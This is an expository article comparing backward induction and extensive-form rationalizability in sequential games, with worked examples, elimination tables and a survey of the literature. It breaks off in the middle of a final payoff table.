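# Does a sequential-game prediction depend on the solution concept? Backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability compared

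## Sequential games, beliefs and surprising moves

A sequential game models a situation in which people, firms or other decision-makers act in turn and what each of them gets depends on what all of them do. Bargaining and the entry of a new firm into a market are standard examples. The model lists the players, the moves open to them at each stage, what each player knows when she moves, and how much she values each possible outcome. Predicting how the game will be played also requires a solution concept, a rule that assigns predicted strategies or outcomes to each game. Game theorists have proposed many solution concepts, which sometimes give different predictions for the same game.

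Much of the disagreement concerns surprising moves. Suppose a player makes a move that her opponent was certain she would not make. His best move depends on what he now expects from her. Under backward-induction reasoning, he expects rational play from then on, whatever happened before, so he can treat her move as a mistake with no bearing on what she does next. Under forward-induction reasoning, he treats her move, if he can, as a deliberate step in a rational plan and predicts her later moves from that plan. Backward rationalizability is the general version of backward-induction reasoning, and extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) is the standard non-equilibrium version of forward-induction reasoning.

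### A game with four moves

Ann moves first and can either stop the game or go on. If she goes on, Bob has the same choice, then Ann again, then Bob one last time. The game can be drawn as a tree in which each node is a point where a player chooses, each branch is a move, and each path ends in a pair of payoffs, numbers that measure how much the players value that ending. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) works through a tree of this shape. The payoffs below are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the choices reported in that paper.

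| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both go on, Ann stops at her second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the last turn | 1 | 4 |
| Nobody ever stops | 5 | 3 |

A strategy fixes a move for every node at which the player might have to choose, including nodes that the strategy itself keeps the game from reaching. Some authors, including Perea (2010) in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, leave those nodes out; Perea notes that this makes no difference to his results. Ann has two nodes with two moves at each, so she has four strategies, and so does Bob. The outcome is the path of moves they actually play. The sixteen pairs of strategies lead to only five outcomes, and in eight of the pairs Ann stops at once. Two predictions can therefore give the same outcome but differ on what Bob would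 have done if Ann had gone on.

Backward induction solves the tree from its last decision to its first. At the last turn, Bob stops because he prefers 4 to 3. Ann foresees this and stops at her second turn, since stopping gives her 2 and continuing would give her 1. Bob therefore stops at his first turn, where he also gets 2 instead of 1, and Ann stops at her first turn to get 3 instead of 0.

Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, under which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose Ann stops at once, and Bob plans to stop at his first turn but go on at his last. Neither can gain by changing plan, because play never reaches Bob's last turn, even though going on there would lose him a point. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that could stand alone as a game. The only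 subgame-perfect equilibrium here has both players stopping at every turn, which is also the backward-induction solution.

The game has perfect information because players move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. If instead, after Ann has gone on once, both players write their next choices on slips of paper at the same moment, the game has imperfect information. Ann must then choose without knowing whether Bob has just stopped. The two nodes where she might be, one after each of his moves, form an information set, which is a group of nodes that the player moving there cannot tell apart.

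If Bob does not know whether stopping at once is worth 3 or 1.5 to Ann, the game has incomplete information, even if he sees every move she makes. Theorists usually model this by giving each player a payoff type, which is private information that helps determine the payoffs. *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta 2024; published in *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, February 2026) gives an example in which two traders each know the size of their own endowment but not of the other's.

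In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero at every ending, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Ann and Bob's game is not zero-sum, because their payoffs add up to 8 if nobody stops and to 3 if Ann stops at once.

### What Bob believes when Ann goes on

At his first decision, Bob gets 2 if he stops. If he goes on, he gets 1 if Ann stops next and 4 if she goes on, since he can then stop on his next turn. If he assigns probability p to Ann going on, his expected payoff from going on is 1 + 3p, which is more than 2 when p is above one third.

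Bob gets p by using Bayes' rule to update the beliefs he held before play. Suppose he initially saw a 90% chance that Ann would stop at once, a 6% chance that she would go on and then stop, and a 4% chance that she would go on twice. When she goes on, he discards the 90% and rescales the rest. The probability that she will go on again is 4/(6 + 4), or 40%, so Bob should go on. But if he had been certain that she would stop at once, the same calculation would be 0/0, and Bayes' rule would not determine p.

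In the backward-induction solution, Ann stops at once with certainty, so a Bob who believes in that solution can move only after an event to which he gave probability zero. An analyst must still specify what Bob would believe at that point, even if play never gets there, because whether Ann does well to stop depends on what Bob would do if she continued.

Game theorists deal with this by giving each player a whole array of conditional beliefs, one for each point where she may have to move. The array is called a conditional probability system, and in the version that Catonini and Penta use it meets two conditions. At any point h in the game, the player gives probability 1 to opponents' strategies that could have led to h. And beliefs at an earlier point h and a later point h′ fit together by the chain rule

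μ(E | h) = μ(E | h′) × μ(h′ | h),

where E is any event that involves reaching h′, and μ(h′ | h) is the probability, judged at h, that the opponents play in a way that allows h′. When μ(h′ | h) is positive, this is just Bayes' rule. When it is zero, both sides are zero whatever the player believes at h′, so the rule puts no limit on the new belief. A solution concept for sequential games has to supply the limit from somewhere else.

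Take first the answer that Ann made a mistake. Bob was sure that she planned to stop at both her turns. He sees her go on, concludes that her hand slipped, and keeps his view of her plan. He therefore expects her to stop at her second turn, sets p to zero, and stops. Battigalli and De Vito make this precise by separating a player's plan from her behaviour, which most formal models of players' reasoning run together. In their account Bob may give up the belief that Ann has done what she planned, but he always believes that she will follow her plan from now on. They call this belief in continuation consistency. If it holds, if players plan optimally, and if everyone believes both things about everyone else at every point in the game, the backward-induction plans follow in any perfect-information game without relevant ties. (A relevant tie is a pair of endings that give the same payoff to the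 player whose choice separates them.)

Suppose instead that Bob assumes Ann's first move was part of a plan. She could have had 3 by stopping at once. Going on and then stopping would give her at most 2, so she would not plan that if she were rational. Going on twice could give her 5, but only if Bob goes on at the last turn. So if her move was deliberate, she expects him to do that, and she will go on again. Bob therefore sets p to one and goes on, then takes his 4 at the last turn and leaves her with 1. This reasoning relies on strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if she gives it probability 1 at every point where what she has seen does not contradict it. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, and her first move does not contradict that, so he still believes it after she goes on.

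Both readings have Ann stopping at once, so an observer who only saw the game played as predicted could not tell them apart. They differ over Bob's reply, and each makes an awkward assumption. On the mistake reading, Ann has just slipped, yet Bob gives no weight to the chance that she will slip again. On the plan reading, Ann never slips, but she must have badly misjudged Bob, since her plan benefits her only if he gives up a point at the end. Battigalli and De Vito call this hypothetical Ann a "simpleton". We cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether a slip or a misjudgment is more likely.

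Catonini and Penta argue that, without the assumption of equilibrium, backward-induction reasoning allows a player to treat a surprising move as a mistake but does not require it. Backward rationalizability restricts what Bob may expect in the rest of the game but lets him believe anything about how play reached that point. Treating every surprise as a mistake is a further assumption, which they call belief persistence and trace to equilibrium thinking. In one of their examples, this assumption removes a strategy that backward rationalizability keeps. Perea's description fits the looser view, since his backward-induction player takes past choices for granted and draws no new conclusions from them. "Mistake" is therefore a convenient label for the backward answer, but the answer depends only on players not using past moves to predict future ones.

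### Where the two answers come from

Treating a surprising move as a mistake is the older reading in formal theory. In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed perfect equilibrium to exclude equilibria that prescribe unreasonable behaviour in parts of the tree that play does not reach. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) found that this did not remove every difficulty. He renamed the old notion "subgame perfect" and introduced a stricter one based on trembles. Every player has a small chance of making any move by accident, and the analyst examines what happens as that chance approaches zero. While the chance is positive, every move has positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies.

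The solution concept in *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) specifies what a player believes at every information set, on or off the expected path, and requires each decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. The beliefs again come from a limit of small deviations. Kreps and Wilson claimed that some single conjecture about the opponents' strategies could always account for such beliefs, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false.

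Forward induction goes back to examples by Elon Kohlberg, who with Jean-François Mertens built the idea into a theory of stable sets of equilibria in 1986. Others tried to add it to sequential equilibrium by restricting the beliefs allowed after a surprising move. Perea points out that this can fail because restricting beliefs cannot restore a strategy that sequential equilibrium has already excluded. In his opening example, only one of the second player's strategies is part of any sequential equilibrium, and forward-induction reasoning recommends a different one.

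In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) asked what can be inferred about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information alone, without assuming that they have reached an equilibrium. His answer for sequential games became EFR. In *Strategic Rationality Orderings*, Battigalli (1996) gave EFR a foundation in players' beliefs. He based it on what he called the rationalization principle, under which a player should always try to interpret what she learns about her opponents by assuming that they are rational. When several explanations fit a surprising move, EFR uses the one that credits the opponent with the highest degree of strategic sophistication. Battigalli developed the concept further in 1997, and many authors, including Battigalli and De Vito, now call it strong rationalizability.

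Like extensive-form rationalizability, backward rationalizability does not assume equilibrium, but it came much later. Antonio Penta and Andrés Perea developed it independently in the 2010s as an extension of backward induction to games with hidden moves. The version by Catonini and Penta also covers games with unknown payoffs.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Writers often call a prediction robust without saying what it is robust to. The word can refer to at least four questions, which have different answers in Ann and Bob's game.

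1. Does the prediction survive a change of solution concept? That Ann stops at once does. Bob's reply does not: he stops under backward induction and goes on under EFR.

2. Does it survive a change in the payoffs? Lower Ann's payoff from stopping at once from 3 to 1.5. Backward induction gives the same answer at every node. Under EFR, however, Bob's reply flips. Ann could now go on in order to stop at her second turn and collect 2. That plan needs Bob to go on only once, which he might rationally do, whereas the plan of going on twice needs him to blunder at the end. The new plan credits Ann with more sophistication, so Bob expects her to stop next, and he stops first. The payoff that changed belongs to an ending that is no longer possible when Bob moves. Backward reasoning ignores such payoffs, and forward reasoning feeds on them.

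3. Does it survive a change in what players believe about payoffs? Let Ann's payoff be 3 after all, but let Bob treat 1.5 as possible, though most unlikely. Under EFR he still stops, because after the surprise an Ann with the lower payoff is the more sophisticated explanation. Catonini and Penta show that backward rationalizability collects every strategy that some specification of players' beliefs about one another's types would support in a matching equilibrium concept. Forward induction needs more care. According to *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026), extra restrictions on beliefs can change the set of predicted paths without simply shrinking it, but restrictions that concern only initial beliefs about types do sharpen the prediction.

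4. Does it survive a change in who sees what? Return to the slips of paper. If Ann is sure that Bob will write "stop", her own slip makes no difference to her, and she may as well write "go on". Bob can then no longer rule that out, and backward rationalizability allows him either move. EFR still has him going on.

The prediction that Ann stops at once holds under all of these changes, though it would fail if stopping at once gave her less than 0, because she would then go on. The prediction of Bob's reply fails each of the four tests under at least one of the concepts. Anyone with a model of a sequential game likewise needs to find out which of these changes its prediction holds under, and the first step is to compute what each concept predicts.

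## Computing both predictions

All the procedures below are applied to a game with the same four moves as Ann and Bob's first game but new payoffs. Ann (player 1) stops (3 for her, 0 for Bob) or goes on. Bob (player 2) then stops (1, 2) or goes on. Ann then stops (2, 1) or goes on. At the last turn, Bob chooses c (0, 5) or d (4, 3).

Each player has four strategies. For Ann, "go–stop" means going on at her first turn and stopping at her second. For Bob, "stop–c" means stopping at his first turn and choosing c if play reaches his last turn. The table gives the payoffs for each pair of strategies, with Ann's payoff first.

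| Ann's strategy | Bob: stop–c or stop–d | Bob: go–c | Bob: go–d |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop–stop or stop–go | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| go–stop | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| go–go | 1, 2 | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |

### Backward induction

1. Find a decision node where every move ends the game.
2. Select the move that gives the most to the player choosing there.
3. Replace the node with the payoffs that follow from that move.
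4. Repeat until no nodes remain, keeping a record of the move selected at each one.

At the last turn Bob chooses c, which gives him 5 instead of 3. Ann would then get 0 by going on at her second turn, so she stops and gets 2. Bob would get 1 by going on at his first turn and gets 2 by stopping, so he stops. Ann would get 1 by going on at the start and gets 3 by stopping, so she stops. The solution is stop–stop for Ann and stop–c for Bob, and the outcome is (3, 0).

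The second step requires a single best move, which may not exist when there are relevant ties. It also requires the player to know which node he is at, so the procedure does not apply to games with hidden or simultaneous moves.

### Backward rationalizability

Backward rationalizability gives the same prediction here. It takes more steps, but it also works when moves or payoffs are hidden. Catonini and Penta define it as a procedure that starts with every combination of a payoff type and a strategy, then deletes combinations in rounds.

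The definition uses sequential best replies. A strategy is a sequential best reply to a conditional probability system if, at every point in the game, no other way of continuing would give the player a higher expected payoff under the beliefs she holds there. "Every point" includes points that the strategy itself keeps play from reaching. Each round applies the following steps to every combination still on the list.

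1. Look for a conditional probability system to which the strategy is a sequential best reply for that type.
2. Accept the system only if, at each point h, every opponent strategy with positive probability coincides from h onwards with some strategy that survived the previous round for the same type of opponent.
3. Delete the combination if there is no acceptable system.

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing, which eventually happens in every finite game. The second step restricts what each type of opponent may do next, but not which type a player may think she faces, so after a surprise she can draw any conclusion about her opponent's type. In the four-move game both players know the payoffs, so each has one type and only the strategies matter.

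| After round | Ann's surviving strategies | Bob's surviving strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | all four |
| 1 | stop–stop, stop–go, go–go | stop–c, go–c |
| 2 | stop–stop | stop–c, go–c |
| 3 | stop–stop | stop–c |

In round 1, go–stop drops out because it gives Ann at most 2, while stopping at once gives her 3. Go–go survives because Ann might be certain that Bob will play go–d, which would give her 4. Stop–go also survives because Ann might be certain that Bob will stop at his first turn and, if he goes on instead, become certain that he will choose d. Both of Bob's strategies that end in d drop out because c is better at his last turn whatever Ann has done.

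In round 2, Ann compares her options at her second turn. All of Bob's remaining strategies end in c, so going on there would give her 0 and stopping would give her 2. This removes stop–go and go–go. None of Bob's strategies is removed in this round. At his first turn he may still believe that Ann is playing go–stop, even though round 1 deleted it, because go–stop coincides with stop–stop from that turn onwards, and stop–stop survived. This belief supports stop–c. He may also believe that she is playing go–go, which supports go–c.

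In round 3, Ann's only remaining continuation is to stop at her second turn. Bob therefore expects 1 from going on and 2 from stopping, which eliminates go–c. A fourth round deletes nothing. The result is the backward-induction solution, as in every game with perfect information, no uncertainty about payoffs and no relevant tie.

### Working backwards with hidden information

The rounds above require searching over whole systems of beliefs, which becomes laborious in larger games. Catonini and Penta give an equivalent procedure for finite games that considers beliefs at only one point in the game at a time.

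1. Start at the points where the current moves end the game. Treat the rest of the game from each such point as a separate one-shot game. For each payoff type, delete every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the opponents' remaining types and strategies. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
2. Move back one point. Keep only the strategies whose continuations survived at all the points that come next, and carry out the same repeated deletion on them.
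3. Continue back to the start of the game.

In the four-move game, one player moves at a time and all later moves are already solved at each step, so the procedure is the same as backward induction. It goes beyond backward induction in the example with two traders, who each know only their own endowment. Each endowment is indivisible and has size 1 or 2. Ann first chooses between barter and joint production. Under barter, both traders decide simultaneously whether to commit to a swap. Committing costs a small amount ε, below one half, and the swap takes place only if both commit. Under production, each trader gets three quarters of the combined endowments, less a cost γ between one quarter and one half.

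Under barter, a trader with 2 will not commit, because she would pay ε for a chance to receive 2 at best. A trader with 1 can therefore swap only with another trader who has 1, so she would pay ε for no gain. Nobody commits, and each trader keeps what she has.

At her first choice, Ann chooses production if she has 1, because it gives her at least 1.5 − γ, which is more than 1. If she has 2, production gives her 2.25 − γ when Bob has 1, which is less than 2, and 3 − γ when Bob has 2, which is more. Both choices survive for this type because the procedure does not restrict her beliefs about Bob's endowment. For instance, if γ is 0.4, she prefers production when she thinks it more than 20% likely that Bob has 2.

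The procedure sometimes keeps strategies that the definition deletes. In one of Catonini and Penta's examples, a player can end the game for a payoff of 3 or enter a further stage. One of her strategies is to end the game but plan to play a move called s if the further stage were reached. Any belief that makes s her best move there also makes the stage worth at least 4.5 to her, so under that belief she should enter it. The definition therefore deletes the strategy. The backwards procedure keeps it because ending the game and planning s are each sensible under some belief, and the procedure does not check that the belief is the same. The extra strategies never change the predicted behaviour. Each one matches a strategy that the definition keeps, except at points that its own moves prevent play from reaching, and the procedure and the definition allow the same behaviour in every continuation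 of the game.

An analyst can compute backward rationalizability by working backwards because it has a property that Catonini and Penta call continuation-game consistency. Its predictions for the game from any point onwards match its predictions for a separate game that begins at that point. EFR does not have this property, so an analyst cannot compute it by solving the end of the game first.

### Extensive-form rationalizability

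Pearce originally defined EFR by deleting strategies in rounds, and readers found the definition hard to interpret. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, restated it as restrictions on how players revise their beliefs. A player changes her view of her opponents only when play contradicts it, and the lists from successive rounds are the hypotheses she can turn to, ordered from weakest to strongest. Each round applies the following steps to every strategy.

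1. At each point h where the player might move, find the latest earlier round in which some of the opponents' surviving strategies reach h. The player's belief at h may give positive probability only to strategies that survived that round.
2. Keep the strategy if it is a best reply, at every point that it does not itself rule out, to some system of beliefs that meets this condition.

The procedure stops when a round leaves the lists unchanged. It differs from backward rationalizability only in its restriction on beliefs at h: EFR concentrates them on whole surviving strategies that reach h, whenever there are any, whereas backward rationalizability concentrates them on surviving continuation strategies.

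| After round | Ann's surviving strategies | Bob's surviving strategies | What Bob must believe at his first turn in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | all four | Ann plays go–stop or go–go |
| 1 | stop–stop, stop–go, go–go | stop–c, stop–d, go–c | Ann plays go–go |
| 2 | stop–stop, stop–go | go–c | Ann plays go–go |
| 3 | stop–stop, stop–go | go–c | Ann plays go–go |

Round 1 again removes go–stop, because it gives Ann at most 2 when she could get 3. It removes only go–d from Bob's strategies. Stop–d stays because Bob never reaches his last turn if he plays it, and Battigalli's definition doesn't restrict what a strategy does at a turn it rules out.

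In round 2, Ann expects Bob to play one of his three remaining strategies. Go–go would give her 1 or 0 against them, so it drops out. At his first turn, Bob must now believe that Ann is playing go–go, because it is the only one of her strategies left after round 1 that reaches his turn. She would give up 3 only if she were aiming for 4. Against go–go, he gets 5 by going on and then choosing c, and 2 by stopping, so stop–c and stop–d drop out.

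In round 3, neither of Ann's remaining strategies reaches Bob's first turn. Bob therefore returns to the round-1 list, still believes that she is playing go–go, and still goes on. Ann expects Bob to play go–c, which would give her 2 or 0 if she went on, so she stops at once. Nothing changes, so the procedure ends.

EFR predicts that Ann stops at once and that Bob would go on if she did not. Backward induction also predicts that Ann stops at once, but that Bob would stop too if she did not. The outcome is (3, 0) under both. This agrees with a general result for perfect-information games without relevant ties, which Battigalli proved and Heifetz and Perea (2015) later proved more directly in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*.

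EFR cannot start from the end because Bob's choice at his first turn depends on what Ann gave up to get there. If the game began at that turn, Ann would not have given up 3, so in round 1 both going on and stopping at her next turn would be reasonable for her. By round 2 she would expect Bob to choose c and would stop, so in round 3 Bob would stop at his first turn. In the full game he goes on there because Ann turned down 3.

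Critics, including the game theorists Philip Reny and Kaushik Basu, objected that EFR assumes common knowledge of rationality at points that players with such knowledge would never reach. Battigalli replied that the theory needs to be common belief only at the start of the game. When Ann continues, Bob still believes that she is rational but no longer believes that she expects him to play rationally. This reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't address another worry Battigalli raises, that a player might deliberately act in a way that looks irrational to mislead her opponent. EFR rules this out by assuming that everyone uses the same hierarchy of hypotheses.

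### The same calculations without beliefs

When the players know each other's payoffs, an analyst can compare payoffs instead of searching for beliefs. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* describes one such procedure for each concept. The one for extensive-form rationalizability is due to Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson (1998). Both procedures start by listing, for each decision node, all the strategies of either player that can reach it. A strategy is strictly dominated at a node if another strategy on that node's list, or a random mixture of several, gives the player moving there a higher payoff against every opponent strategy on the list.

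- For backward reasoning, strike a dominated strategy from the list at that node and at every earlier node.
- For EFR, strike it from every list. If this leaves a player with no strategies at some node, make no further deletions there.

In each round, both procedures remove every strategy that is dominated at the start of the round. In the four-move game, they differ from the first round. At Ann's first turn, stop–stop dominates go–stop. Backward reasoning removes go–stop only from the list for Ann's first turn and keeps it on the list for Bob's first turn. EFR removes it from both lists, so Bob has only go–go to consider.

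Under backward reasoning, round 1 also eliminates go–d. Bob's only remaining strategy at Ann's second turn is then go–c, so round 2 eliminates go–go there and at both earlier nodes. Bob then faces only go–stop at his first turn, so round 3 eliminates go–c. Under EFR, round 2 eliminates stop–c and stop–d because they give Bob 2 against go–go, while go–c gives him 5. It also eliminates go–go, which does worse than stop–stop at Ann's first turn.

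Perea calls "forward induction" a slightly misleading name, since the procedure for EFR deletes strategies both forward and backward. With three or more players, the dominance calculation also allows a player to believe that her opponents' strategies are correlated. Battigalli showed that allowing such beliefs does not change EFR in games with perfect information, but it can in other games.

### Does the order of elimination matter?

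An analyst working by hand may miss a deletion or make the easy ones first, which is harmless under backward rationalizability. When an opponent has more strategies left, a player may hold more beliefs about him, and those beliefs can support more of her own strategies. A missed deletion therefore leaves the list too long for a while, but it cannot cause the analyst to delete a strategy that belongs in the final answer.

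The analyst also cannot finish with too many strategies, provided she continues until nothing more can be deleted. Every remaining strategy is then a sequential best reply to beliefs that the list of remaining strategies allows. Such a list would also have survived every round of the fastest elimination, so it cannot contain any extra strategies. Catonini and Penta use this argument to prove that the order of deletion never changes the result.

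The argument fails for EFR because deleting a strategy can make the restrictions on beliefs tighter or looser. If go–go is on Ann's list and go–stop is not, Bob must believe at his first turn that she will go on again. If both are on the list, he may expect her to stop. If neither is, no strategy on the list reaches his first turn, so he has to base his belief on an earlier list.

Chen and Micali (2013), in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*, illustrate the consequence with a game of Reny's that has the same structure as the four-move game here. They delete conditionally dominated strategies, those strictly dominated at some information set they reach, in two orders, the fastest possible one and one based on backward induction. Both sequences carry over step by step to the four-move game.

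| Step | Delete everything possible | Delete in backward-induction order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann's go–stop, Bob's go–d | Bob's go–d |
| 2 | Ann's go–go, Bob's stop–c and stop–d | Ann's go–go |
| 3 | nothing | Bob's go–c |
| 4 | nothing | Ann's go–stop |
| What remains | Ann: stop–stop, stop–go; Bob: go–c | Ann: stop–stop, stop–go; Bob: stop–c, stop–d |

In the right-hand column, go–stop is still available at step 2. Against go–c, it gives Ann 2 while go–go gives her 0, so go–go is eliminated first. At step 3, go–stop is Ann's only remaining strategy that reaches Bob, and he does better by stopping against it. None of Bob's strategies survives both orders, but Ann stops immediately in both.

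Chen and Micali prove this for all finite games without chance moves in which players know the payoffs and remember their own past moves and information. For any two orders of elimination, each player's surviving strategies under one order can replace her surviving strategies under the other without changing where the game ends. The possible endings are the same even if Ann's strategies come from one complete elimination and Bob's from another.

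The order of deletion can change the strategies that survive EFR but not the outcomes, whereas backward rationalizability yields the same strategies in any order. Under EFR, an analyst who only wants to know where the game will end can therefore delete strategies in any order. One who wants to know how Bob would react to a surprise has to delete everything possible in every round, because the rounds also rank the strategies by how rational they are. The fastest order deletes go–stop before go–go, so go–go ranks higher and is Bob's best explanation of Ann's move. The backward-induction order reverses that ranking. Perea points out that EFR works only if all the players agree on the ranking, and that backward reasoning in general cannot be described by a single ranking that holds throughout the game.

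### Common errors

- **Comparing strategies when the question is about outcomes.** A program that compares the surviving strategies in the four-move game will find that backward induction and EFR disagree. If the analyst wants to know what will happen, she should compare the endings that those strategies lead to. If she wants to know what would happen after a deviation, equal endings are not enough.

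- **Discarding deleted strategies too early.** Go–go drops out in round 2 of EFR, but Bob still needs it in round 3 to explain how play reached him. An analyst who reconsiders every strategy in each round and keeps only the latest lists would conclude that Bob may now believe anything, and would wrongly bring stop–c back. Pearce's version avoids this by considering only strategies that survived the previous round, and Battigalli proved that it gives the same lists round by round. The safest course is to keep the list from every round.

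- **Deleting whole strategies from beliefs under backward rationalizability.** It is tempting to reason that since Ann would never play go–stop, Bob cannot believe in it at his first turn. That would have him go on, which is the EFR answer. Only the part of her strategy that lies ahead of him has to be among the survivors.

- **Using weak dominance as a shortcut.** A strategy is weakly dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose Ann chooses between two moves, after each of which Bob chooses between two endings. After her first move she gets 1 or 0, depending on his choice, and after her second she gets 1 in any case. Bob gets 0 everywhere. Weak dominance removes the first move, but EFR keeps it, because Ann might be certain that Bob will choose the ending that gives her 1. Chen and Micali use this game to show that deleting weakly dominated strategies can exclude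 payoffs that EFR allows.

- **Counting strategies under different conventions.** The EFR table keeps both stop–stop and stop–go for Ann because they differ only at a turn that she has ruled out. If the definition required a best reply there too, stop–d would drop out in round 1 and stop–go in round 2, leaving one strategy for each player. Bob would still go on at his first turn, and the game would still end with Ann's first move.

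## Checking whether the two must agree under perfect information

In the four-move game, backward induction and EFR gave different predictions for Bob's reply but the same ending. Battigalli proved in 1997 that in any finite game with perfect information, no chance moves and no relevant ties, every combination of strategies that survives EFR leads to the same ending as backward induction. The theorem covers only the path of play, so the two concepts' predictions can still differ elsewhere in the tree.

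An analyst who only wants to know where the game will end can therefore skip the EFR calculation if her model passes three checks.

1. Players move one at a time, and each sees every earlier move.
2. The players know one another's payoffs.
3. At each decision node, no payoff of the player moving there appears below two different branches.

The third check is for relevant ties. A player's payoff may appear twice below the same branch, because a later choice separates the two endings. The tie matters only if the same player makes that choice, in which case the check at the later node will find it.

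Some versions of the result rule out harmless ties too. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, assume that no player is indifferent between any two endings. The exact size of the payoffs doesn't matter, however. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, counts a strategy as rational if it is best under some beliefs and some utility function that fits the player's ranking of the endings. Forward induction based on this looser notion still selects the backward-induction outcome, so the analyst need not know the players' attitudes to risk.

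Battigalli's theorem also covers the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. This procedure does not reliably match EFR in general, but it gives the same outcome when there are no relevant ties. In some games without such ties, the two procedures also keep the same strategies in every round. These games include those in which two players take turns to stop or go on, and those in which nobody moves more than once on any path.

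### Why the outcomes coincide

Battigalli's proof used properties of Kohlberg and Mertens's stable sets of equilibria, and he said he knew of no more intuitive argument. Heifetz and Perea gave a direct proof. They define the rounds of EFR through strong belief, and their rounds keep the same plans of action as Pearce's and Battigalli's. Perea's *Why forward induction leads to the backward induction outcome* (2018) then split the result into four steps, which also explain why the order of deletion doesn't affect the outcome.

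1. Describe each round of EFR as one operation on a list of strategies. The operation keeps a strategy if it is a best reply to beliefs that strongly believe the opponents' current list. At points that no listed strategy reaches, the player may believe anything.

2. Compare a long list with a shorter one. The shorter list can support extra behaviour at nodes that none of its strategies reach, but never along the paths that it can produce.

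3. Conclude that every complete order of deletion leaves the same outcomes, as Chen and Micali had found by comparing payoffs.

4. Show that backward induction is one of these orders. Start at the last decisions, delete every strategy that reaches a node and makes the worse choice there, and move back. Without relevant ties, only one ending remains. EFR uses another order, so it must leave that ending too.

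The second step shows how Bob's replies can differ while the outcome stays the same. In the four-move game, both orders eventually delete all of Ann's strategies that reach Bob. Later rounds then no longer test his reply against what she would do next, so each order can leave a different reply. Ann still tests her first move against whichever reply survives, and neither reply gives her a reason to give up 3.

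Catonini's *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (2018) proves the theorem with an argument that also covers simultaneous moves. It treats backward rationalizability as an order of deletion that may stop before the deletion is complete. Completing the deletion can remove more outcomes but cannot add any, so every EFR outcome is backward-rationalizable. Meier and Perea (2024) obtain the same inclusion from a new concept that combines both kinds of reasoning. With perfect information and no relevant ties, backward rationalizability leaves only one outcome. Since EFR always leaves at least one outcome, it must leave that same one.

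### What a relevant tie can do

The next game fails only the third check.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann goes on, Bob stops | 0 | 2 |
| Both go on, Ann stops at her second turn | 1 | 1 |
| Bob chooses left at the last turn | 3 | 4 |
| Bob chooses right at the last turn | 0 | 4 |

Bob gets 4 from either move at his last turn, which is a relevant tie. Ann also gets 0 at two endings, but Bob's choice separates them, so that tie is harmless.

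Backward induction does not determine Bob's move at the last turn. If the analyst assumes he goes left, Ann continues at her second turn to get 3, Bob continues at his first turn to get 4, and Ann continues at the start. If the analyst assumes he goes right, Ann stops at her second turn, Bob stops at his first, and Ann stops at the start. A tiny bonus to Bob for either final move would therefore determine whether the predicted play reaches the last turn or ends at the first.

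Backward rationalizability and EFR can both be applied despite the tie, but they no longer allow the same outcomes. Under backward rationalizability, Ann may go on because she expects Bob to continue and then choose left. Bob may expect her to stop at her second turn, since that is her best choice if she thinks he will choose right. He then stops, and the game ends with 0 for Ann and 2 for Bob. EFR excludes this ending because Ann gave up 2 to go on and would get only 1 by stopping at her second turn. Bob therefore concludes that she is aiming for 3 and will go on again, so he goes on too. Both concepts exclude the ending in which Ann stops at her second turn, and both allow the other three.

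One response to ties is to require caution, which means that players never completely rule out any of their opponents' strategies. In 2021, Aviad Heifetz and colleagues built this requirement into a version of EFR called prudent rationalizability, which they defined by deleting strategies. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) defines it by restricting beliefs. Players can give a strategy an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number, so they can treat one possibility as infinitely more likely than another without dismissing the other. De Vito proves that the remaining strategies are those that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, with every possible deletion made in each round. Together with Battigalli's theorem, this means that caution cannot change the outcome of a perfect-information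 game without relevant ties.

Caution doesn't always settle the outcome when there is a tie. In the game above, a cautious Ann can still go on if she expects Bob to continue and thinks it more than two thirds likely that he will then choose left. If left gave her 2 instead of 3, however, going on could never give her more than stopping at once, and it might give her less. Prudent rationalizability would then rule out going on, while EFR would still allow it because Ann may be certain that Bob will choose left.

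If Ann goes on anyway, Bob has trouble explaining her move. Under EFR, he would conclude that she is rational and was certain of left, but a cautious player is never certain of that. On De Vito's reading, prudent rationalizability gives priority to caution, so Bob keeps believing that Ann is cautious and stops believing that she is following a strategy EFR allows. Prudent rationalizability then permits either reply in this version of the game.

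Another proposal is to let players break ties by considering one another's payoffs, for example by returning good or bad treatment in kind. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, argues for refinements of this sort. He also notes the objection that if Bob cares how Ann fares, his payoffs should already reflect it. An analyst who accepts this objection has to correct the payoffs, which may remove the tie.

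### What each concept assumes about reasoning

A shorter game, with no relevant ties, makes it easier to compare the beliefs behind the concepts.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
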